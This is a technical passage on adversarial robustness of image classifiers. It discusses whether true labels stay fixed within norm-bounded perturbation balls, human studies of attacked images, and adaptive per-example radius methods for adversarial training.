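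The measurements also rule out the most literal version of Balaji and colleagues' explanation. No CIFAR-10 test image lies within 0.22 of a training image of another class, so the misclassified test images of deer are not inside the balls around training images of birds. If wrong labels inside the balls reduce test accuracy, they must do so indirectly. For example, a network that learns to ignore faint outlines in one image may also ignore them in others, where they are the main evidence of the class. This mechanism would also be expected to produce high accuracy on the training balls and low accuracy on test images, so Yang and colleagues' figures do not exclude it.

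They tested their explanation by adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to improve generalization. With TRADES at a weight of 6, dropout raised robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set from 48.58% to 52.32% and shrank the gap between training and test images from 42.65 to 26.49 points. Clean accuracy hardly changed, from 84.46% to 84.69%, and remained nine points below ordinary training. With plain adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy. Poor generalization therefore explains part of the loss, but the experiments don't show what causes the rest.

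### The nearest image is only an upper bound

Separate balls can still cross the true boundary. If another image has a different true label, the difference between the two images is a perturbation that changes the label of the first, so

ε*(x) ≤ distance from x to the nearest image of another class.

The true boundary lies between x and that image, and may be very close to x. Suppose the only training examples on the number line are at 0.05 and −0.95, with the true boundary still at 0. They are 1.0 apart, so their balls stay separate up to a radius of 0.5. But at ε = 0.1 the ball around 0.05 contains negative numbers. A nearest-neighbor classifier puts its boundary at −0.45. It gives every point in each ball the label of the example at the center, but it is wrong for every number between −0.45 and 0.

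The deer in the ball around Balaji and colleagues' bird do not appear in the training set, so that example cannot be ruled out by measuring distances between training images. Those measurements do refute the broader claim that the balls around different training images overlap, at least for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

The bound is also loose. The l_∞ distance between two CIFAR-10 images is the largest difference between any of their 3,072 corresponding colour values, so the images are at least 0.212 apart if a single value differs by 54 grey levels. Even two photographs of the same animal would usually differ by more than that in at least one value.

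The smallest distance also depends on how many images a dataset contains. Risse and colleagues used 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and found a minimum of 0.27, while Yang and colleagues used all the training images and found 0.212. On MNIST the minimum fell from 0.88 to 0.737. A larger collection would contain closer pairs, even though the true boundary would be the same.

A theoretical result suggests how close the nearest image of another class could be if the collection included every possible image. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) shows that, for any class of images of a given size that meets a mild condition, at least 99% of the images in the class are very close to some image outside it. As images get larger, that distance shrinks towards zero relative to the typical distance between two random images, in any l_p norm. The result also holds for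 classes as people define them, but nearly all possible images look like random noise, so it doesn't show that a typical photograph of a bird is close to an image of a deer.

Low contrast can also make ε*(x) small. If a house number is 8 grey levels lighter than its background, an attacker with a radius of 4/255 can turn the image into a blank patch by darkening the digits by 4 levels and lightening the background by 4. A number with a contrast of 100 levels would need a radius of 50/255. In both cases ε*(x) is at most half the contrast, because it also counts changes that make an image unrecognizable. The distance to the nearest image of another class does not account for this, because the dataset has no blank patch with another label.

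*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) sets its radii by assuming that the true label survives every perturbation of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but only up to 4/255 on SVHN, where many images have low contrast. The separation between SVHN images would allow a radius of almost 12/255, and Yang and colleagues trained on them at 8/255. The 4/255 limit is a judgement about what people can see, and measuring the distances between images cannot show whether it is right.

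## Perturbations inside the ball that change what people see

Someone has to look at a perturbed image to find out whether it still fits its label. On MNIST, balls of radius 0.3 around training images of different digits never overlap. Yet when Tramèr and colleagues changed each pixel in 100 test images by at most 0.3, people saw a different digit in 21 of them.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

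A perturbation inside the ball can make a classifier disagree with people in two ways. The usual attack changes the classifier's answer but not the true label. A perturbation can also change the true label while the classifier's answer stays the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, described this second failure as a general weakness of deep networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's internal activations, and they traced the problem partly to the cross-entropy loss.

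Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, then linked this failure to training on norm balls. The 2020 paper by Tramèr's group has the same five authors and extends that work. It starts from an input x that the classifier f labels correctly, and calls x* an invariance adversarial example of radius ε if

- the classifier's answer is unchanged, f(x*) = f(x);
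- people's answer has changed to another proper class, so O(x*) is neither O(x) nor "garbage"; and
- x* lies in the ball, ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

The definition needs the size limit because without it, any ordinary 3 that the model mistakes for an 8 would count as an invariance adversarial example for every 8 in the dataset. If the label assumption holds at radius ε, no invariance adversarial example exists within ε. The model trained to call a grey value of 0.49 "light" has one, because people call that value dark.

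Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 paper includes a simple classifier with this fault. It turns every pixel black or white at a threshold of 0.5 before a network classifies the digit. Almost all MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so a perturbation of 0.4 pushes few of them across the threshold and the classifier is very robust. But an attacker can use the same 0.4 to draw grey strokes on the empty background, and the threshold erases them before the image reaches the network. In the paper's example, two images that any person would read as a 1 and a 4 become identical after thresholding.

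One classifier can have both faults at once. Jacobsen and colleagues studied a classifier that decides which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. It measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates, and it is almost 100% accurate on test data. An attacker can slide a point along the outer sphere, shifting more of its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier assigns it to the inner sphere. The attacker can also push a point from the inner sphere to the outer one along the ignored coordinates without changing the classifier's answer. The first attack works only on points from the outer sphere and the second only on those from the inner sphere, so testing with just one attack would miss the other fault.

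### Building a different digit

To find invariance adversarial examples on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues started from training images of digits other than the one in the image they were attacking. They rotated these by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to 6 pixels in a 28-pixel-wide image, sheared them and resized them, assuming that people would still read the same digit. Then they chose the transformed image closest to the one they were attacking.

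For l_0, where the aim is to change as few pixels as possible, the algorithm marks the pixels on which the two images differ by more than 0.5 and groups them into regions. Some regions may be unnecessary, because removing the strokes on the left side of an 8, for example, is enough to turn it into a 3. The algorithm therefore tries every combination of regions and uses a generative model of digits to score how convincing each result looks. This step halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

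For l_∞, the algorithm moves every pixel towards the other image by at most ε. If full ink is 1, a new stroke reaches only 0.3 at ε = 0.3, and an erased stroke is still at 0.7. At ε = 0.4 the values are 0.4 and 0.6, so the new digit is nearly as dark as the remains of the old one. This helps explain why the attack often failed and why it did better at the larger radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

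Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on the same new digit. The evaluators all agreed on 98% of the unaltered images.

| Perturbation | Images in which people saw a new digit |
|---|---|
| l_0, automated | 55% |
| l_∞ of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| l_∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l_∞ of 0.4, automated | 37% |
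| l_∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

(For the l_0 attack, the paper also counts 34 images that kept their label and 18 without a consensus. With the 55 successes these add up to 107, so at least one figure must be wrong.)

At a radius of 0.4, careful editing by hand more than doubled the success rate, so the automated figures are lower bounds on how many balls contain another digit. Hand editing helped much less at 0.3, the radius that Mądry and colleagues used. The assumption that the label stays the same throughout the ball therefore fails for at least a fifth to a quarter of MNIST images at 0.3, and for nearly all of them at 0.4.

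### Models that keep the old answer

Tramèr and colleagues then ran several published models on the successful images and compared their predictions with the new labels people had given. The table shows this agreement alongside ordinary robust accuracy, which uses the original labels. Binary-ABS is a defence that thresholds its input, like the simple classifier above.

| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
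|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| PGD training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The agreement figures at 0.3 come from only 21 images. The undefended network matched people's new answer on seven of them, and the two robust models matched it on none. But all five robust models in the study agreed with people less often than the undefended network did, under the l_0 attack and at both l_∞ radii. The undefended network did worse at 0.3 than at 0.4, probably because a smaller change is less likely to alter a model's answer even when it changes the digit people see.

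A mathematical guarantee of robustness doesn't help when a perturbation changes the digit people see. In 2019 Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that their network gives the correct test label for at least 87% of MNIST test images under every l_∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 of their automated examples at 0.4. People saw a new digit in 37 of them, but the network gave the original label for 96. It agreed with people on 63%, about the same as a network that never changed its answer. On the handmade examples, people saw a new digit in 88% of cases and the network agreed with them in 12%, about as often as a random guess among ten digits.

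The proof correctly shows that the network's answer stays the same throughout the ball, but this amounts to 87% robust accuracy only if the correct answer stays the same too.

### The effect of a larger training radius

The models in the table differ in design as well as robustness. To isolate the effect of the radius, Tramèr and colleagues trained one network design with PGD at l_∞ radii from 0 to 0.4 and tested every version on the same invariance adversarial examples. The larger the training radius, the less often the network's labels matched people's. Matches on the l_0 examples also became less frequent as the size of the l_1 balls used in training increased.

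The damage also extended beyond the training radius. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, yet it missed more changes of digit at 0.3 and above than an undefended network did. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 missed more of these changes than an undefended one. A smaller ε therefore reduces these errors but doesn't remove them, even if every training label inside the ball is right.

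*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) looked for similar failures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but used large, visible perturbations meant to make the image unrecognizable instead of turning it into another class. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network kept its correct prediction every time, while a separate recognition model, used as a stand-in for people, got only about 49% right. A pilot with five people gave results in the same direction. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success, but more robust networks showed no sign of being more vulnerable to it. The evidence for Tramèr and colleagues' stronger finding, that adversarial training makes the problem worse, is still limited to MNIST and to changes that turn one digit into another.

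### Why a simple distance forces a choice

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a better radius would not fully solve the problem, because the distance ranks how similar images are differently from people. Suppose replacing the bird in an image with a fish takes a perturbation of size 4, and people would still recognize the bird under noise of size 10. With a radius below 4, every label in the ball is right, but training doesn't protect against the noise, so the model may be too sensitive to it. With a radius of 10, the ball includes both the noisy bird and the fish, so a model that is robust throughout the ball labels the fish a bird.

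Let ε*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input that people label differently. A distance measure is misaligned with people's labels at x if some input with the same label as x is farther away than ε*(x). A radius below ε*(x) then leaves out inputs that should keep the label, and a larger radius includes at least one that shouldn't. This argument applies to each example separately, so giving every example its own radius doesn't solve the problem.

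Choosing too large a radius is worse than choosing one that is too small. If the radius is too large, a model that meets the training goal must misclassify some inputs. A model trained with a small radius only lacks a guarantee, and it may still classify the noisy bird correctly. A classifier that always agreed with people would avoid both problems. The argument therefore shows that robustness within norm balls cannot be the whole goal, but it doesn't show that every classifier must fail in one of these ways.

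Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the misalignment with ImageNet photographs. A perturbation with an l_2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm is imperceptible. The same will happen in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small perturbation. They also cite a perturbation with an l_∞ norm of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class.

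Copying an image's label to its neighbours is safer under some norms than others. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) lists MNIST digits of different classes that are unusually close together. A 3 and a 7 differ in 63 pixels, and a 7 and a 9 are 19.9 apart in l_1. Under l_0, l_1 and l_2, such pairs can be closer than an image and a noisy copy of itself. Under l_∞, both pairs are almost as far apart as two images can be, so l_∞ is safer for copying labels. However, the handmade digits at 0.4 show that it is not safe enough at that radius.

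A perfectly aligned distance would remove the choice, but building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Conversely, a perfect classifier would give an aligned distance, equal to 0 between two inputs of the same class and 1 between any others. This result covers only perfect alignment, so it doesn't rule out an imperfect distance that is much better than l_∞.

### Features that are too robust

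The certified network doesn't do badly on ordinary test images, even though it ignores changes that turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues explain why with a small artificial dataset.

Each input has a first value of +0.5 or −0.5, and people label the input by the sign of this value alone. The second value is +1 or −1. Among all possible inputs, it matches the true label just over half the time, so it barely predicts the label. But people who assemble datasets remove unusual inputs, and in the resulting dataset the second value matches the true label, say, 95% of the time. Each input also has many other values, which are noisy and only weakly predict the label.

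A classifier that uses only the second value is right about 95% of the time on the tidied data, and no l_∞ perturbation smaller than 1 can change its answer. By the usual measure, it is accurate and very robust. But a perturbation slightly over 0.5 can reverse the first value, which also reverses the true label. At a radius of 0.99, an attacker can therefore make this classifier disagree with people on every input. The classifier with the highest clean accuracy has the opposite weakness. Its answer can change when the true label does not, because it also relies on the many weak values, as in the example from Tsipras and colleagues.

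Tramèr and colleagues call the second value an overly robust feature. They suggest that the number of dark pixels is an example in MNIST. It has little to do with whether a digit is an 8, since anyone can write an 8 with a thin pen, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and perturbations of 0.4 don't destroy it. A network can also fit such large balls in training because MNIST digits are centred and upright, so the images that would contradict the network never appear.

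This suggests adding the missing variety back. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who first rotates and shifts each digit slightly and then adds an l_∞ perturbation. Robustness at large radii became harder to achieve, as it should if many of the labels there are wrong. The networks also agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did so less often than an undefended network.

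### CIFAR-10 at the standard radius

The obvious objection to the MNIST experiments is that the perturbations are too large. A radius of 0.3 is 77 grey levels, almost ten times the 8 levels usual on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained strongly robust models, and they expected the same conflict to appear on other datasets once such models existed for them.

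By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had trained a much more robust network for CIFAR-10, which set a record by classifying 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images that it got wrong, rating their confidence as high or low, and also labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4 labelled the attacked images as a fourth rater.

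An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. For 39% of the invalid images, about 284, most raters made the same mistake as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these deceptive, because the attack had drawn recognizable features of the wrong animal or vehicle. The other invalid images were ambiguous and no longer showed a clear object.

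Most of the 2,629 errors were thus real errors by the network, but the benchmark also counted the deceptive images as failures. On those images, the network changed its answer because the picture had changed, and people agreed with the new answer. Invariance adversarial examples are the opposite case, in which the picture changes and the network's answer doesn't. The study could not count these because nobody checked the 7,371 images on which the network kept the original label.

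Those unchecked images also matter for the estimate of human accuracy. On average the three people gave the original label for about 1,675 of the 2,629 images, or 64%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of the other 7,371 right:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%.

The same sum gives 85.31% for GPT-4, which got 1,160 of the 2,629 right. The human figure is an upper bound for these images because it assumes people would get all the other 7,371 right, and people make mistakes on CIFAR-10 even without an attack. If they got 93% of the 7,371 right, the human total would be about 85%.

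The attack accounts for only some of the missing 10 points. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. If that means percentage points, they got about 89% of the originals right, so roughly 290 of their 954 average errors would have happened without the attack. The attack would then account for 6 or 7 points out of 100, close to the 7.3% of test images that the validity rule rejects. That is lower than the 10% the paper's summary suggests, but still far too high for an assumption that is supposed to hold for every image.

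Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Wrong labels therefore explain why no network should score 100% on this benchmark, but not why the best network is so far behind people.

Three raters is a very small sample, and these three belonged to the research team and knew that the images had been attacked. *SCOOTER* (2025), which presents a method for testing whether people notice adversarial changes, argues that such studies need "sufficiently large samples of reliable and unbiased human data". All three raters lost at least 21% in accuracy on the attacked images, so the effect doesn't depend on one careless rater. The exact count of 727 is much less certain because it depends on the validity rule, which accepts some lucky guesses and rejects some images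 that were unclear from the start.

Later work at the same radius only partly confirms this. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) concerns a defence that combines predictions made at several image resolutions. It reports that successful attacks within 8/255 on CIFAR-100 "not infrequently" also changed what people saw, but this is an informal observation without a count. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a larger study, in which 330 people judged whether images had been perturbed at radii from 1/255 to 8/255. People can notice a perturbation and still recognize the object, so the study doesn't measure how often labels change.

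If attacks used in testing can produce invalid images, attacks used in training may do so too. Bartoldson and colleagues show one example, a picture of a horse altered by the ten-step PGD attack from their training recipe. It looks like something between a horse and a dog, but its label in training would still be "horse". They don't estimate how often this happens.

### Larger perturbations and sharper images

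Attacks such as AutoAttack are designed to change a network's answer, and any effect on people is accidental. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tried to fool people on purpose. They showed each of 399 participants either unaltered images, images from an ordinary attack, or images designed to mislead both people and the network. To make the misleading images for MNIST, a team member edited the digits by hand. For CIFAR-10, an algorithm attacked the network while also reducing the image's similarity to the original under SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 attacks, they instead used SSIM to keep the image looking like the original.

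| Dataset and budget | People's accuracy, unaltered | Ordinary attack | Attack meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l_0, about 4.5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, l_∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

At the same radius, whether people still recognized the image depended on the direction of the perturbation. Participants were about as confident about the edited digits as about the originals, so they probably saw a different digit clearly. Their confidence dropped sharply on the CIFAR-10 images, many of which may have become unrecognizable without resembling another class. The label assumption fails in both cases.

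The l_2 budget here is twelve times today's standard 0.5, and the l_∞ budget is about three times the standard 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people, but add that ordinary attacks might then fail too.

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 × 32 pixels, so a cat's face may be a few dozen coloured squares, and people might resist the same attack on a sharper photograph. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. They asked 119 people to sort the photographs into nine groups, such as dog, bird and crab, after seeing each one for a fifth of a second.

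Perturbations made by attacking an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of people's answers at an l_2 budget of 30. When the perturbations were aimed at a class chosen in advance, people picked that class about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Mixing in a photograph of the intended class within the same budget had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference, so brief viewing does not explain the effect of the perturbations.

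High resolution therefore doesn't protect people, but the budget was again large. According to Gaziv and colleagues' project page, attack studies typically use l_2 budgets of up to 3, and two natural photographs are typically about 130 apart. A perturbation of length 30 shifts the colour values by a root mean square of about 20 grey levels, although people tolerate random noise of that length well. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people began to choose the intended class more than 10% of the time at a budget of about 9. On images of this size, a perturbation within the standard ImageNet limit of 4/255 has an l_2 length of at most about 6, so the experiment doesn't show that labels change within that limit.

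The choice of network mattered as much as the budget. Perturbations of the same length from an ordinarily trained network hardly affected people. Perturbations from a network adversarially trained at an l_2 radius of 3 had more effect than those from one trained at a radius of 1, but training at 10 did not increase the effect further. Adversarial training thus makes a network respond to some of the same changes as people, and attacks on the network find those changes. This would explain why the label assumption looked safe when researchers attacked undefended networks, and why Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of invalid images when they attacked the most robust network available.

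## Giving each example its own radius

A radius of 8/255 appears to be too large for some images and too small for others, so several research groups have replaced ε with a separate radius for each training image and left the rest of the objective unchanged. The best radius would be just under ε*(x), the distance to the true boundary, but that distance is unknown, so these methods estimate a suitable radius from the behaviour of a network, usually the one they are training.

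### Testing radii during training

Balaji and colleagues proposed the simplest version in 2019. Their method, instance-adaptive adversarial training, stores a radius for every training image and adjusts it once per epoch. It begins with a warm-up of a few epochs, in which every CIFAR-10 image has a radius of 8 grey levels. Without the warm-up, the radii would shrink before the network had learned anything, because attacks on an untrained network succeed easily.

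After the warm-up, the algorithm does the following for each image:

1. It runs a ten-step PGD attack with a radius 1.9 grey levels larger than the stored one. If the network still predicts the original label, the larger radius becomes the candidate.
2. If that attack succeeds, the algorithm tries the stored radius. If the network withstands this attack, the stored radius is the candidate.
3. If both attacks succeed, the candidate is 1.9 levels smaller than the stored radius.
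4. The new radius is 0.9 times the stored radius plus 0.1 times the candidate.
5. The algorithm attacks the image once more, at the new radius, and trains the network on the result with the original label. If the network misclassifies the image even without an attack, it trains on the unaltered image instead.

Suppose the stored radius is 8. If the attack at 9.9 fails, the new radius is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 9.9 = 8.19. If the attacks at 9.9 and 8 both succeed, the new radius is 7.81. A radius moves by at most 0.19 levels per epoch, so it would take about 42 epochs of successful attacks to fall from 8 to zero. This smoothing keeps one lucky attack from changing the radius much. The method needs up to three PGD searches per image, while standard adversarial training needs one.

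On CIFAR-10 the average radius settled at about 11 grey levels, above the standard 8, and the radii spread further apart during training. Balaji and colleagues looked at sample images from both ends of the range. Many with small radii were ambiguous, and a perturbation of 16 levels visibly turned them into another class. Those with large radii kept their class under the same perturbation. This suggests that the radii partly track the true boundary between classes, although the evidence is the researchers' own impression of selected images.

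### What instance-adaptive training gained and lost

The table compares instance-adaptive training with standard adversarial training at 8/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack at the same radius.

| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed radius | Clean, adaptive | Robust, fixed radius | Robust, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
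| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.85% | 91.34% | 44.84% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 59.58% | 68.80% | 25.49% | 24.36% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 90.67% as the clean accuracy of the adaptive CIFAR-10 WideResNet.)

With adaptive radii, ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, correctly classified 406 more of the 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 test images than it did with a fixed radius, but 120 fewer of the attacked ones. Lowering a fixed radius also raises clean accuracy and reduces robustness, so Balaji and colleagues trained networks at every fixed radius from 1/255 to 8/255. The adaptive networks had a better combination of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack than any of the fixed-radius networks. The larger CIFAR-10 network improved on both measures, but its accuracy on attacks made against a separately trained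 copy fell from 62.77% to 58.20%.

The trade-off was much larger on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 networks in this table differ only in how they set the radius. The columns after the first give accuracy under attack at four radii.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius, 16/255 | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| Adaptive radius | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

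The adaptive network is better up to 8/255 and worse from 12/255. These figures look high next to RobustBench's because the attacker had to make the network choose a randomly selected wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. The only fixed-radius network in the comparison was trained at 16/255. A network trained at a fixed 8/255 would presumably also have higher clean accuracy and less robustness at 16/255 than that one, so the ImageNet results don't show how much of the gain comes from giving each image its own radius.

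### Training at the model boundary

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, took a more direct route. For an image that the network classifies correctly, let d(x) be the distance to the model boundary. Their method, max-margin adversarial training, tries to increase this distance for every image up to a limit d_max:

minimize over θ: Σ max(0, d_max − d(x_i)) + β Σ L(f_θ(x_j), y_j).

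The first sum runs over the images that the network classifies correctly, and the second over those it misclassifies even without an attack. The constant β sets the balance between the two sums.

There is no formula for d(x) in a deep network, so the first sum is hard to minimize. Ding and colleagues solve this by using the nearest boundary point. Let δ* be the smallest perturbation that reaches the model boundary, and let ℓ(δ) be the highest output for a wrong class minus the output for the correct class at x + δ. This difference is negative where the network is right and zero on the boundary. If a weight update lowers ℓ at δ*, the point x + δ* is now on the correct side of the boundary, so the boundary has moved away from x.

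In one dimension, suppose that ℓ(δ) = 2δ − 1, which puts the boundary at a distance of 0.5. An update that lowers ℓ by 0.2 everywhere gives ℓ(δ) = 2δ − 1.2 and moves the boundary to 0.6. The distance has grown by the drop in ℓ divided by its slope, 0.2/2 = 0.1. In general, if ℓ is smooth and the nearest boundary point is unique,

∇_θ d(x) = −(1/s) ∇_θ ℓ(δ*),

where s is the rate at which ℓ rises with distance at the boundary. Gradient descent on the loss at x + δ* is therefore gradient ascent on the distance. (The printed formula omits the minus sign, but the accompanying text has the direction right.) A weaker version of the result covers networks with ReLUs. In practice the method uses cross-entropy at x + δ* instead of ℓ, because the gradient of ℓ jumps whenever a different wrong class comes closest.

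The radius for each image is then its current distance to the model's decision boundary. To estimate it, the trainer runs PGD at a starting radius, say 8 grey levels. If the attack succeeds, the trainer bisects between 0 and 8 along the attack's direction to find where the prediction changes. If the attack fails, it searches outward along the same direction, up to a maximum. Because the search checks only one direction, it may miss a nearer boundary point and overestimate the distance. The radius grows as training pushes the boundary away, and an image whose distance exceeds d_max no longer contributes to the update.

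Training with a fixed radius ε usually lowers the loss at a point other than the nearest one on the decision boundary. Ding and colleagues show that if ε is smaller than d(x), the distance from x to that boundary, standard adversarial training increases a lower bound on d(x). If ε is larger, it increases only an upper bound, so d(x) itself may not grow.

In the earlier example with training points at −0.05 and 0.05, a fixed radius of 0.1 swaps the two points and makes the boundary swing. In max-margin training, both points reach the boundary at the same place, where the effects of their opposite labels cancel, so the boundary doesn't move. But this happens wherever the boundary lies between the two points, so nothing moves it to the middle. The method also has no information about the true boundary, so it would push the model's boundary out to d_max even if people would assign a different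 label at a smaller distance.

Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, reach the same gradient differently. They pick points on the model's decision boundary and express each point's position as a function of the network's weights, so ordinary gradient descent can move it. The points need not be the ones nearest to the images, and the loss allows a separate target distance for each image. On small and medium-sized networks, they report robust accuracy comparable to the best methods of the time.

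### Other signals for the radius

Later methods set the radius with less computation or with a different judge.

*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2022) sets each image's radius without extra searches. In its customized adversarial training, every image starts with a radius of zero. Each time the image comes up, the trainer adds 0.005 to the radius (about 1.3 grey levels) and runs one PGD attack. If the attack fails, the image keeps the larger radius, up to a cap of 8/255, which takes seven failed attacks in a row to reach. If it succeeds, the network trains on the successful perturbation and the radius returns to zero. The method also softens the label as the radius grows.

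Part of their motivation was that a large radius can do harm even when the network fits every ball. They trained three versions of a network on CIFAR-10, at radii of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and attacked all three at 0.01. Robust accuracy on the training images was above 99% for all three, but on the test images it fell from 69.79% to 69.06% and then 66.04% as the training radius grew. This agrees with the view of Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues that poor generalization causes much of the loss in accuracy.

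Yang and Xu (2022), in *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, argued that the robust network is the wrong judge of its own radii, because adversarial training has already shifted its boundary. They added a calibration network, a second classifier that learns only from unaltered images. After each attack it classifies the perturbed image, and s is the amount by which its highest class probability exceeds the probability it gives the original label. The radius for the next epoch is

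ε_new = min(8/255, ε_old × ρ/s),

where ρ is the overshoot that the method tolerates. If the calibration network still prefers the original label, s is zero and the radius goes to the cap.

Suppose ρ is 0.2, the radius is 8 grey levels, and the calibration network assigns an attacked picture of a bird probabilities of 0.7 for "deer" and 0.2 for "bird". Then s is 0.5 and the radius drops to 3.2. If s is only 0.1 after the next attack, the radius doubles to 6.4. Yang and Xu raise ρ from 0.05 to 0.3 late in training, so the network trains on mild perturbations first and stronger ones later. When they raised the cap on the radius by 25%, clean accuracy fell from 88.31% to 86.93%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 48.89% to 51.72%, so some images benefited from a radius above the standard one.

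Confidence can also set the radius directly. In *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) multiply 8/255 by exp(αm), where m is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of a wrong one. With α = 0.5, for example, an image classified correctly with certainty gets a radius of about 13 grey levels, an image on the decision boundary gets 8, and an image misclassified with certainty gets about 5. They reason that the same perturbation raises the loss least on images the network already classifies well, so those images need larger perturbations to be useful in training.

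Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, use the rank of an image's confidence for single-step training. They order the 128 images in each batch by the probability that the network gives the true label. With r = 1 for the least confident image, the budget in grey levels is

8 + 2 [tanh(r − 8) − tanh(120 − r)].

The paper says it ranks images from most to least confident, but the formula fits the paper's stated aim only if that order is reversed. The budget runs from 4 for the least confident images to 12 for the most confident. Since tanh switches from −1 to 1 within a few ranks, only about eight images at each end get a different budget, and the remaining 112 or so keep the standard 8.

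The idea came from an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues split each batch into 32 groups by confidence and changed the budget of one group at a time. Cutting the budget from 8 to 4 for the four least confident images raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47. A larger budget for low-confidence images could trigger catastrophic overfitting, even though they were a small part of the batch. High-confidence images could take larger budgets, which slightly improved robustness but sometimes lowered clean accuracy.

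The next table isolates the effect of giving each CIFAR-10 example its own radius, as far as the published comparisons allow. Changes are in percentage points, and all attacks have a radius of about 8/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) tries to lower the output for the correct class relative to the highest output for any wrong class.

| Method | Signal that sets the radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
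|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-adaptive training | success of PGD at a larger radius and at the current one | +4.06 | −1.20 | PGD, 1,000 steps |
| Customized training, radius only | failed attacks since the last success | +7.59 | +1.96 | PGD |
| Calibration network | a clean-trained classifier's answer on the attacked image | +3.65 | +0.66 | AutoAttack |
| Confidence-ranked budgets, budget only | rank of the true label's probability in the batch | +0.97 | +0.28 | C&W, 20 steps |

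The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because customized training used a different network from the other three and the attacks vary in strength. The common pattern is that clean accuracy improves more than robust accuracy.

### The circularity of reading the radius from the model

All of these signals come from a network, and none measures ε*(x). *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes instance-adaptive training as ensuring that all images in a ball belong to the same class, but the algorithm only checks whether one PGD attack changes the network's prediction. A successful attack may mean that the true label has changed or that the network is weak there.

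Suppose again that inputs are numbers, the true boundary is at 0, and a flexible classifier wrongly labels everything between 0.1 and 0.45 negative. A positive training example at 0.5 is 0.5 away from the true boundary but only 0.05 from the classifier's. An attack of radius 0.1 succeeds, so instance-adaptive training shrinks the radius, even though the true label is positive throughout the ball. Standard training at a fixed 0.1 would have forced the classifier to correct part of its mistake.

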